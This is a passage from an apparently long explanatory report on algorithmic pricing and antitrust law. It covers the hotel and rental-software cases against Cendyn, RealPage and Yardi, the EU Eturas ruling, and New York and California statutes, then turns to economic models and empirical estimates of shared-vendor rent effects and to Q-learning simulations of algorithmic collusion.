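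The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked the court whether petrol stations that use the same formula in Excel have also conspired. The judges agreed that using common software is not enough to show a conspiracy. They said the spreadsheet was different because the stations would run it separately, whereas Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' data and acted as a single decision-maker for most of the market. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested in 2017 replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob." If Bob may not collect confidential pricing information from every competitor and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

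The two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions, as A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* says, but on different questions. The Ninth Circuit never considered whether the Las Vegas hotels had a rim, meaning an agreement among themselves, because the guests had dropped the point. The Atlantic City decision is the first from an appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege to claim a hub-and-spoke conspiracy through an algorithm, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. The two groups of guests also described the data flows in largely the same software differently, and neither appeals court had evidence of how it worked. The Atlantic City guests now have to prove that Cendyn pooled the data.

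### How strictly should courts judge pooled data?

By the end of 2024, whether a claim survived depended on the use of confidential data. According to Holland & Knight's (2024) summary of the decisions, plaintiffs could proceed if they alleged that users knowingly gave an algorithm competitively sensitive information that it would use to set everyone's prices. But judges disagreed about whether such an arrangement was ordinary price fixing.

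In the Tennessee renters' case against RealPage, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in December 2023 that the renters had plausibly alleged a conspiracy. He found it most persuasive that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that RealPage would collect the same from competitors and use all of it in its recommendations. Landlords could still reject a recommendation. Crenshaw applied the rule of reason, so the renters would have had to prove harm in their local rental markets.

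A year later, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, took the stricter view in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*. The renters alleged that property managers gave Yardi sensitive data and followed the rents it recommended. The managers had never met as a group, but Lasnik wrote that their use of an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement or change its unlawful nature" (quoted in MLex, *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed*, 2024). He held that the per se rule applied. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024) contrasts his decision with the Tennessee ruling. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge in Washington applies per se treatment for algorithmic price-fixing claims* notes that the decision broke with several others on pricing algorithms.

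The choice of rule greatly changes what renters must prove. Under Lasnik's approach, proving the agreement proves the violation, and renters need evidence about rents only to show their losses. Under Crenshaw's, they could prove that landlords knowingly pooled their data and still lose if the economists could not agree on whether rents rose. The approaches differ partly because the same conduct can be described in different ways. Exchanging data sometimes has innocent uses, and courts have traditionally judged it case by case, but landlords who agree to charge what a common adviser recommends are fixing prices, even if they check the advice first.

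Neither judge has applied his rule to evidence at a trial. Strupp reported that the Tennessee court dismissed the claims against the settling defendants with prejudice, so the renters in the settlement cannot bring them again. In Seattle, the judge dropped ten out-of-state defendants for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reported that in autumn 2026 the court largely denied Yardi's request for judgment without a trial and let the renters demand evidence from landlords.

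### What a judge found in Yardi's source code

Renters had also sued Yardi in a California state court over the same rent-setting product, once called RENTmaximizer and now Revenue IQ. They alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords submitted confidential leasing data knowing that Yardi would use it to calculate their competitors' rents. The parties agreed to first resolve whether the program used one client's data in its recommendations to another. Yardi gave the renters its source code.

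In his October 2025 order in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Michael Markman found that Yardi's program could not use data entered by one landlord when recommending rents to another. Yardi's information about competitors' rents came from its agents, who phoned buildings and posed as prospective tenants. A user typically chose three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment, and the program could take those properties' rents into account. One optional rule also used coefficients derived from nationwide data, which included prices, to forecast how many apartments a building would have available in 30 days.

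The renters replied that price fixing does not require pooled data, and that rents can be commercially sensitive even if a landlord will quote them to a caller. Markman accepted the second point, but the landlords had not agreed to give Yardi the information. Yardi had obtained it by a ruse, which Markman called the opposite of the scheme the renters had alleged. California treats even vertical price-fixing agreements, those between firms at different levels of a supply chain, as illegal per se, while federal law judges them under the rule of reason. California's stricter rule did not help the renters, because Markman found only a lawful software license and no agreement on prices. He granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute.

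Because the law requires an agreement, it matters a great deal whether Yardi learned the rent next door from a landlord's database or from a phone call, though the difference may matter little to a tenant. Markman's ruling concerned the theory in one complaint, and it does not bind the federal court in Seattle, which has allowed the same question to go further.

| Case | Did the vendor pool confidential data? | Did users have to follow it? | Result so far |
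|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas hotels | Guests did not allege it | No | Hotels and Cendyn won |
| Atlantic City casino-hotels | Guests alleged it | No, but they allegedly accepted 90 percent | Case continues |
| RealPage renters, Tennessee | Renters alleged it | No | Judge chose the rule of reason; settlements followed |
| Yardi renters, Seattle | Renters alleged it | They allegedly followed the recommendations | Judge chose the per se rule; case continues |
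| Yardi renters, California | No, according to the source code | The judge did not need to decide | Yardi won |

No court on this list required plaintiffs to show that users had to accept the recommendations. How often users accepted them still mattered as evidence, because competitors who nearly always follow the same advice seem more likely to have agreed to follow it.

### Europe and the message to travel agents

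European Union law bans both agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices," a looser category in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. The Court of Justice applied this idea to a shared platform in *Eturas* (2016).

Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system saying that discounts on online bookings would be capped at 3 percent, and then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps to do so. There was no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with each other.

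The court held that an agency could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice if it knew about the message and kept using the system without objecting. The agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the plan, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. The court left it to the Lithuanian courts to decide what each agency knew, but said they could not infer that an agency knew about the message just because it was sent.

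Silence therefore matters more in *Eturas* than in most American decisions. The Las Vegas hotels could lawfully choose Cendyn even if they knew that their competitors had done so, but a travel agency that knew a platform had capped everybody's discounts would have had to act. The facts also differ, because Eturas announced a specific common limit on price competition, whereas Cendyn calculated a recommendation for each hotel. EU law still allows a firm to watch its competitors and adapt to them independently.

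### Statutes that name the software

Some American states have legislated before courts agree on what counts as an agreement among competitors that use the same pricing software. New York amended its antitrust law, the Donnelly Act, in October 2025 and was the first state to ban landlords from using pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive. The law, as quoted in Newsday, covers software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms." It bars landlords from pooling any type of rental data for pricing, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance is narrower because it applies only to programs that use nonpublic data from competitors.

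New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025, as scheduled (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). RealPage had already sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice and analysis, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that rent-pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow.

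By the end of September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan had granted a preliminary injunction against the law. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in its free-speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. That wording suggests a close case, and a preliminary injunction is not a final ruling. But the decision points to a weakness in laws that ban a recommendation itself. A recommended rent is advice, and a state needs a good reason to forbid advice, particularly if the adviser used only public information.

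California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry and depends less on banning pricing advice. The law makes it illegal to "use or distribute a common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price or commercial term."

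The coercion rule applies to a vendor that pressures its clients, even if the clients never agreed on anything with each other. The conspiracy rule adds less because conspiracies were already illegal. A third provision may matter more in practice because plaintiffs under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage where someone examines the code, as in *Mach*.

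### When each seller has its own algorithm

Harrington's two online booksellers, each with its own program, would be very hard to sue under any of these rules. If both programs settled at the monopoly price, a plaintiff could show parallel prices but would also need plus factors. Both sellers have a motive to collude, but so does every seller. Charging the monopoly price is not against either seller's interest, because undercutting is unprofitable for a patient seller that expects retaliation. The plaintiff would also find no meetings or assurances between the sellers.

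In the Las Vegas case, Bea stated the general rule that competitors may watch each other and arrive at the same conduct under "the pressures of an interdependent market" without breaking Section 1. The rule covers tacit collusion between human managers, and it does not depend on whether a person or a program watches the competitors.

The booksellers would lose this protection if they agreed on how to use their programs. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. The sellers had agreed to use pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices, and Topkins wrote code to carry out the agreement.

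Sellers whose agents run on one developer's AI model fall between these examples. Each contracts with the same company and may know that its competitors do too. If the developer does not combine their confidential data, the sellers are much like the Las Vegas hotels and have probably done nothing unlawful under *Gibson*. The Third Circuit's distinction between separate spreadsheets and a single decision-maker is harder to apply. Each seller runs its own copy with its own instructions, as with Excel, but a trained model, unlike Excel, has tendencies of its own that influence the price. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm might cover a shared model that reads competitors' advertised prices, though a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

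The Federal Trade Commission can also challenge "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute, which does not require an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court set aside an order against makers of lead additives for petrol that had separately adopted similar pricing practices. The court required evidence of anticompetitive intent, or at least the absence of a legitimate business reason. A seller that bought a learning program to improve its profits would usually have such a reason.

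### Should tacit collusion by algorithms be illegal?

Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defense of the present rule in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). He argued that a seller in a concentrated market cannot help thinking about how its rivals will react. If a court found the seller guilty for this and ordered it to set prices as if its rivals did not exist, the court would in effect be telling it to behave irrationally, and enforcing the order would turn judges into price regulators.

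Richard Posner disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). He argued that sellers choose to keep prices high, and that when each counts on the others to do the same, their understanding is close enough to an agreement for Section 1 to cover it. As a judge, however, he applied the settled rule, holding in the *Text Messaging* decision of 2015 that tacit collusion was lawful. He also raised a difficulty much like Turner's, asking how a firm is supposed to decide what to charge if the most profitable price is also the one that gets it into trouble.

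Harrington argued in a 2018 article that the law concentrates on communication partly because nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head. A court can't see whether she keeps her price high because she fears retaliation. But a program's strategy is in its code, which an investigator can read, or test by feeding it a rival's price cut. Harrington therefore proposed making it illegal per se to use pricing algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding a rival for keeping its price up and punishing it for a cut. Firms could then check their programs before using them, which partly answers Turner, because the court would forbid a particular kind of program instead of ordering a firm to ignore its rivals. Sethi would rely on existing law instead.

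Skeptics have doubted that such a rule is needed or would work. Ohlhausen, in the 2017 speech that supplied the "Bob" test, thought some of the alarm about algorithms was excessive and that familiar antitrust law could handle most of the problem. Schwalbe argued in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018) that coordination between programs would be much harder to achieve than legal scholars supposed. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues weakened that argument two years later, at least for simple markets in which both sellers use the same method.

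The objection about workability has held up better. A program that quickly matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival or competing for customers, and a single response can look the same in both cases. Matching also gives buyers a lower price today. A ban on every fast response would discourage programs that make markets more competitive, and Harrington acknowledged the risk of prohibiting efficient algorithms along with harmful ones. An investigator would have to look at the whole pattern, including whether the program cuts prices further than necessary and whether it later leads them back up.

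Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suspect that the high prices in the simulations do not depend on punishment. If they are right, even a precise ban on punishment would miss those prices. A court that applied Harrington's rule to such programs might find no scheme of rewards and punishments to prohibit, while buyers kept paying well above the competitive price.

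## Does a shared pricing vendor raise prices, and how?

No court has decided whether RealPage's software raised rents, so the best evidence comes from economists who compared buildings that used such software with buildings that did not. A shared vendor could raise prices in three ways. It could recommend prices that maximise its clients' combined profit. Even if it aims only to sell licenses, it could design a program for many competitors differently than any one of them would have. The data it pools could also change what sellers know about demand and about each other.

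### Pricing competitors as if they had one owner

Suppose a landlord raises the rent and loses ten tenants, four of whom move to a nearby building that uses the same software. Together, the two buildings have lost only six tenants. A vendor that wanted to maximise their combined profit would therefore recommend a higher rent than either landlord would choose alone. As more buildings sign up, more of the departing tenants move to another client, and the most profitable rent for the group rises. If every seller in a market signed up, the vendor would recommend the monopoly price. Each client could still earn more by undercutting the others, so the vendor would also have to get clients to follow its recommendations.

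A vendor might recommend joint-profit prices by accident. Pricing software has to estimate how many tenants leave when the rent goes up. If it raises rents at several neighboring buildings in the same month, few tenants leave, because nearby rents have risen too. The software may then underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent, and recommend rents that are too high for any one landlord but closer to those that would maximize the landlords' combined profit. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) lists estimation errors like this among the possible causes of joint-profit pricing, along with deliberate design and algorithms that learn to charge high prices.

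### Selling one program to both sides

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, modelled a vendor that has no wish to help its clients collude. The vendor charges a fixed fee and designs its program to earn as much as possible from fees. The model could describe two competing hotels. The number of rooms that hotel 1 sells is

q₁ = a − b·p₁ + d·p₂

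where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the strength of demand that night. The number b measures how many guests a hotel loses when it raises its own price, and d how many it gains when its competitor does. The hotels can't tell a strong night from a weak one in time to change their prices, but the vendor's program can.

With μ as the average of a, and c as the cost of supplying a room, a hotel without any program charges (μ + bc) / (2b − d) every night. If each hotel had its own program that could track demand, it would charge (a + bc) / (2b − d). If demand varies enough, the vendor sells to both hotels, and its program charges

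p = (μ + bc) / (2b − d) + (a − μ) / (2(b − d))

In Harrington's numerical example, b = 1, c = 10, d = 0.6, and a varies evenly between 80 and 120. The formulas give these prices:

| Night | No program | Each hotel's own program | Vendor's program | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 80) | 78.57 | 64.29 | 53.57 | 105 |
| Average (a = 100) | 78.57 | 78.57 | 78.57 | 130 |
| Strong (a = 120) | 78.57 | 92.86 | 103.57 | 155 |

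The vendor's average price is no higher than the hotels would have charged with their own programs, and far below the joint-profit price. But the vendor's price rises by 50 from a weak night to a strong one, exactly as much as the joint-profit price does, while the hotels' own programs would raise it by about 29.

The reason is that a hotel will pay only as much as the program adds to its profit, given that its competitor has signed up. If the vendor raised the average price, both clients would earn more, but a hotel that refused to sign up would gain even more by undercutting its expensive competitor. The program would then be worth less to each hotel, and the vendor would have to lower its fee. Larger price swings don't create this problem, because a hotel that charges one price every night responds only to its competitor's average price and can't exploit the swings.

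Guests lose because they pay most on the nights when they most want a room. In the example, switching from separate programs to the vendor's program costs guests about 43 per hotel and raises each hotel's profit by about 15 before the fee. The loss is less than 1 percent of guests' total benefit, but it would be larger if demand varied more or the hotels were more alike. With separate programs, competition between near-identical hotels would keep prices close to cost even when demand is high, but the vendor's program would raise prices as steeply as it does for hotels that are less alike.

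If demand hardly varies, the vendor earns more by selling to only one hotel and committing it to a high average price. The other hotel then raises its price somewhat. With the same values of b, c and d, the client would charge about 86 on average and its competitor about 81, instead of 79 each.

The finding that average prices stay competitive when both hotels sign up depends on two restrictions that Harrington imposed with competition law in mind. The fee can't depend on the clients' profits, and the program can't take into account whether the competitor is also a client. Without the second restriction, the vendor's program could set the monopoly price when both hotels had signed up and price competitively when only one had. A hotel would then gain little by refusing to sign up. Real vendors know who their clients are, so the finding is reassuring only if something stops them from using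 that knowledge.

Hotels in this model must also charge whatever the program says. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets clients override it. On a night of strong demand, a hotel told to charge 103.57 would earn more by charging about 96 if its competitor followed the recommendation. The vendor prevents this by refusing to serve clients that disobey. The average price again stays competitive, and prices respond more steeply to demand as more sellers sign up and as sellers care more about future profits. But every client in the model always complies, unlike RealPage's clients, and Harrington and Ortner say that a better theory would have to explain partial compliance.

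### A test for an unlawful agreement

Most "plus factors" are weak evidence of a conspiracy when the alleged agreement is to use the same software, because buying a good pricing program can be in a firm's interest whatever its competitors do. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposes examining how prices change as more firms adopt the software.

If firms adopt the software independently, the vendor faces the problem described above. It keeps the average price competitive, so its clients' average price should equal that of firms without the software and should not depend on how many competitors have signed up. If the firms have agreed to adopt the software together, the vendor can act as their cartel manager. It no longer has to worry that a client would rather leave and undercut the rest, so clients' average price exceeds what other firms charge and rises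 with the share of firms using the software.

The test is appealing because nobody needs to see the code. But software may spread fastest where prices would have risen anyway, so an investigator has to account for differences in demand and costs. The test also assumes that a vendor will behave as the model predicts when there is no conspiracy. According to Harrington's *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or even their knowledge. Such a vendor could produce the pattern that the test attributes to an agreement, even if its clients had agreed to nothing.

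Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing software retained him after he began the study, and that nobody funded it.

### What pooled data add

Pooled data can simply improve forecasts. A landlord with one building sees only a few signed leases a month and may take some time to notice that local demand has fallen. A vendor with records from fifty buildings would notice sooner and could recommend lower rents.

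Better forecasts can also weaken competition if every firm gets the same ones, because each firm is then less uncertain about its competitors' prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) examines this effect among firms that use prediction models to decide what to charge each customer. Firms may end up with similar models because they share training data, even if they keep their current customer records separate. The paper suggests that firms are unlikely to break competition law by choosing the same model because it predicts best, but that accepting a worse model to match competitors would look suspicious.

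Pooled data could also help a vendor catch sellers that undercut the others. The sooner competitors notice a price cut, the less the seller gains from it. A landlord can hide a price cut from competitors by offering a free month that appears only in the lease, but a vendor that collects signed leases every night would see the discount the next morning.

A colluding vendor can sometimes keep prices higher by withholding information from its clients. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), whose model Harrington and Ortner summarise, study a vendor that observes demand and wants to maximise its clients' profits. A seller is most tempted to undercut when demand is unusually strong, because it would win many customers immediately and the price war that followed would come when demand was more ordinary. Suppose a price war would cost a seller 100, and undercutting would gain it 60 in a normal month, 80 in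 a strong month and 110 in an exceptional one. A seller that knew the month was exceptional would cut its price. If the vendor recommended the same price in strong and exceptional months, and these were equally common, the seller would expect to gain only 95 and would keep its price up. The vendor therefore does best to recommend the same price across the strongest states of demand.

Under other assumptions, the vendor reveals everything it knows. Hickok (2024) finds this when the vendor is paid a share of its clients' revenue. Harrington and Ortner find it in a model where each client sells in many local markets at once, some strong and some weak. A client that disobeys in one market has no reason to obey in the others, so the temptation to disobey is the same every month, and the vendor gains nothing by hiding which markets are strong. An investigator could check how these theories differ,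 because prices stop rising in the very strongest markets in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model but keep rising in Harrington and Ortner's.

### US apartments from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim provide the most detailed evidence on a shared vendor. They used a commercial database of yearly asking rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. By 2019 it covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, by their estimate about 80 percent of the apartments in large buildings in those areas.

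No public register shows which landlords use pricing software, so Calder-Wang and Kim searched archived lists of users from an industry conference, software companies' announcements of new clients, and management companies' own posts. They assumed that companies kept using a program once they adopted it, which is reasonable because more than 96 percent of RealPage's clients renewed each year. They identified 2.42 million apartments on pricing software in 2019, close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's figures. A more serious limitation is that the database lists each building's manager only for 2019. If a company that used the software took over a building in 2015, the study may wrongly count the building as a user in 2010. Such errors make users and non-users look more alike than they were.

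Calder-Wang and Kim first compared buildings that adopted the software with similarly priced buildings in the same metropolitan area that never adopted it. If the software only helps landlords keep up with the market, its users should cut rents faster in a slump and fill more apartments. If it coordinates them, they should have higher rents and more vacancies in booms and slumps alike. Both explanations predict higher rents and more vacancies in a boom, so only a slump can distinguish them.

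In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, users of the software charged about 4 percent less rent than comparable non-users. From 2014 to 2018 they charged about 2 to 3 percent more, and their occupancy was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower. Users also cut rents more where unemployment rose more. This is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand.

The size of the recession effect is less certain. The estimated rent difference in 2009 grew to about 16 percent when Calder-Wang and Kim predicted adoption from a manager's exposure to the software in other cities, which should remove some local influences. The evidence that users filled more apartments is also weak, because the 2009 difference in occupancy is too small to distinguish from chance in the preferred estimates. The data record asking rents, so a landlord that offered a free month instead of lowering its advertised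 rent would appear not to have cut its price.

### Evidence of coordination

The next comparison was only among users of the software and tested whether their rents and occupancy depended on how many of their neighbors used the same program. The estimates imply that if YieldStar's share of a census tract, a small neighborhood, rises by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users there charge about 0.4 percent more and have occupancy about 0.4 points lower. The effects of LRO's share are somewhat larger for users of LRO, which belonged to a different company until December 2017. For users of either program, the other program's share had no clear effect on rents.

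More responsive pricing would not explain this combination of higher rents and lower occupancy. If the software only moved rents towards their competitive level, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more neighbors signed up. Strong local demand would not explain it either, because buildings in popular neighborhoods should be fuller. Higher costs could explain it without any coordination. If insurance premiums rose most in neighborhoods where the software was spreading, landlords there might have charged more and accepted more vacancies. At the coarser level of zip codes, the estimates for YieldStar are too uncertain to show an effect.

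This comparison resembles Harrington's proposed test, under which the higher rents where more neighbors use the same program would be a sign of coordinated adoption. Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" only to describe prices that fit joint-profit maximisation, and do not claim that the landlords agreed to anything.

To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They found that if one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants on average. If all the buildings in the database do so together, they lose only about 1.3 percent. A landlord in their model maximises

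own profit + τ × profit of other landlords that use the same program

where τ = 0 means that each landlord looks after itself and τ = 1 means that the program's users price as if they had one owner.

Each value of τ implies a markup for every building. Calder-Wang and Kim subtracted that markup from the actual rent to get the cost the building must have had if that value were correct. If it is correct, unexplained changes in this cost should be unrelated to how many similar apartments compete nearby. Otherwise, the calculation counts part of the markup as cost, and the resulting figure moves with local competition.

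From 2009 to 2017, rents fit a model of joint-profit pricing significantly better than one of own-profit pricing, both among YieldStar's users and among LRO's. This comparison does not depend on whether landlords without software priced well. After RealPage bought LRO, the data were not clear enough to distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's clients from competition, perhaps because RealPage continued to run the two programs separately.

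The test found no significant coordination between YieldStar's users and LRO's before the merger. This is what we would expect if the software itself caused coordination among its users, since large professional landlords used both programs. But the result for the weakest form of coordination across the two programs narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so some coordination between their users remains possible.

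LRO did not draw on competitors' confidential leases in the way YieldStar did. If its users also priced jointly, a common decision rule may have been enough, without pooled confidential data. The RealPage settlement restricts the data much more than it restricts the common rule. However, Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to either program's code and cannot say how the prices arose.

### The size of the overcharge

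Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit pricing added $24.90 a month, about 1.4 percent, to the rent of an average apartment on the software in 2019. That is roughly $300 a year, four times what the renters' settlement fund provides per apartment in total for seven years. If RealPage had fully coordinated YieldStar's users with LRO's after the merger, the increase would have been about $53 a month.

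About 4.2 million apartments are priced with RealPage's programs, according to the company's figures. At an extra $24.90 a month per apartment, renters would pay $1.25 billion more a year, though Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion. They consider their estimate a likely lower bound, because landlords who don't use the programs can also charge more when their competitors do. But the estimate extends results from ten cities to the whole country.

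The White House published a much larger estimate in December 2024. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings using the software an average of $70 a month, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

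The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) calculates what would happen to rents if users of the software maximised their joint profit. The Council assumed this coordination and did not test for it. As a shortcut, it used two figures from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. In that draft, a building that raised its rent by 1 percent alone lost 4.79 percent of its tenants, while buildings that all raised rents by 1 percent together lost 1.93 percent. The Council interpolated linearly between the two figures according to the share of apartments on the software.

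If a quarter of a city's apartments use the software, the line gives a loss of about 4.1 percent. The standard formula for a profit-maximising price then puts rents about 5 percent above the competitive level. With Calder-Wang and Kim's revised figures of about 3.3 and 1.3, the same shortcut would give more than 8 percent. Their own estimate of 1.4 percent deserves more weight because it comes from a model that accounts for which nearby buildings used the same program. The Council's $70 counts both of RealPage's programs, so the hypothetical $53 is probably a fairer comparison than the $24.90.

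### Could better pricing explain the higher rents?

The rival explanation is that landlords used to charge too little and the software corrected this. Many building managers followed a simple rule of keeping the building full. In a boom, this rule may stop a landlord from charging more and accepting a few empty apartments. Correcting the mistake raises rents even if the landlord has no competitors on the same software, and it doesn't restrict competition.

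Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates support part of this explanation. From 2009 to 2011, landlords without the software set markups about 49 percent above the level that would have maximised their own profits. From 2016 to 2019, their markups were about 29 percent below that level. In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used the software, it lowered its users' rents overall because those landlords responded faster to the recession. By 2019, faster responses to the market and coordination both raised rents, and coordination had become much more important.

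A simple comparison of rents therefore can't show collusion. A project at the UC Berkeley School of Information found that RealPage use predicted higher rents but did not establish whether coordination was the reason. The 2017 merger might have helped show whether landlords were coordinating, since it put most users of pricing software under one company. But Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. Either the programs had not been coordinating their users, or RealPage had not yet combined the programs.

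Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, writing for PYMNTS in 2026, point out that an effect of about 1.5 percent is small for a cartel. They say this is because apartment buildings are usually almost full. If one landlord raises its rent, the building next door has few empty apartments for the tenants who leave, so the landlords gain little by coordinating. They also argue that an empty apartment has value because the landlord may be able to rent it for more next month. A landlord acting alone could therefore have good reason to tolerate vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim's model leaves this reason out because it treats each year separately. This weakens the case for reading lower occupancy as a sign of coordination, but it does not by itself explain why rents depended on how many neighbors used the same program.

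The data are therefore hard to explain by coordination alone, because users cut rents in the recession, or by a faster response to demand alone, because of the pattern across neighborhoods. It remains uncertain whether the extra markup came from coordination, costs, or better information that landlords had pooled. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate information from collusion. The method is to find the range of rents that competing landlords could have charged, whatever information they had. Rents above that range would require something more, such as the threat of a price war. The preliminary draft sets out the method but does not yet settle the question.

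### Rents after the bans

Bans on the software should eventually provide better evidence. If the software raised rents by coordinating landlords, rents in buildings that had used it should fall relative to other buildings once a ban takes effect. No study seems to have made this comparison yet, either for the bans or for RealPage's settlement.

An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), noted that asking rents had risen in a year by 7.3 percent in New York City and 16.9 percent in San Francisco, both subject to bans. These figures are almost no evidence of the software's effect, because they include buildings that never used it and do not show what rents would have done without a ban. New York's law had been in force for only six months, and the New York metropolitan area was short of more than 400,000 homes.

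The settlement has also produced little evidence so far, because the judge approved it only in May 2026. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before RealPage introduced AIRM, so even their estimate, the best available, describes older programs than the ones the settlement changed.

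## How do separately run learning algorithms reach high prices?

Sellers that run separate programs have no shared vendor to pool their data or give them a common pricing rule. If their prices end up high, the programs must have learned to set them by trial and error. Most of the evidence that programs can do this comes from simulations of Q-learning, a method simple enough to work through one round by hand.

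### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, which in the market Calvano and colleagues simulated is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last round. Each column is a price the program could charge now. The number in each cell, called a Q-value, is an estimate of the seller's total discounted profit if it charges that price in that situation and afterwards always picks the price with the highest estimate.

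After each round the program corrects a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p is the price, and π is the profit the seller has just earned. The round's prices create a new situation, s′, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The discount factor δ again measures how patient the seller is. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one round changes the estimate.

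Suppose each seller can charge only the competitive price of 1.473 or the monopoly price of 1.925, a simplification that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) use in *Artificial Collusion*. The table then has four rows and two columns. Its first estimates are what the seller would earn by charging the same price forever against a rival that prices at random: 5.908 for the low price and 4.555 for the high one. Both sellers happen to have charged 1.925 in the last round. The program tries 1.925 again, the rival does the same, and the seller earns 0.337. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the estimate for the high price in this row becomes

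0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.337 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

If the rival had charged 1.473 instead, the seller would have earned only 0.118, and the new estimate would have been 4.731. The new estimate is therefore almost the same whether the seller is undercut or shares the monopoly profit. If nothing else changed, the sellers would have to share the monopoly profit 22 times from this situation before the estimate for 1.925 exceeded the estimate for 1.473.

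The program has to experiment, because it would learn nothing about the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest estimate. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. In the version they studied most closely, β is 0.000004, so the program prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2 percent after a million.

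A single Q-learning program will provably find the best choice in every situation if its environment doesn't change and it experiments enough. The proof doesn't cover two programs that learn at the same time, because each program's experiments change the profits the other is estimating. Researchers therefore have to run the programs and see where prices settle.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

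Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Two sellers with 15 prices each can produce 225 situations, so each program had 3,375 estimates to learn. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions with each. They treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from about 400,000 rounds to several million.

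The average collusion index, Δ, ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. A little of this could come from the price grid, which does not include the exact competitive price. If both sellers charged the next price above it, Δ would be about 0.12. In the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, Δ averaged 0.85. Prices became constant in 64 percent of those sessions and cycled in the rest, usually repeating every two rounds.

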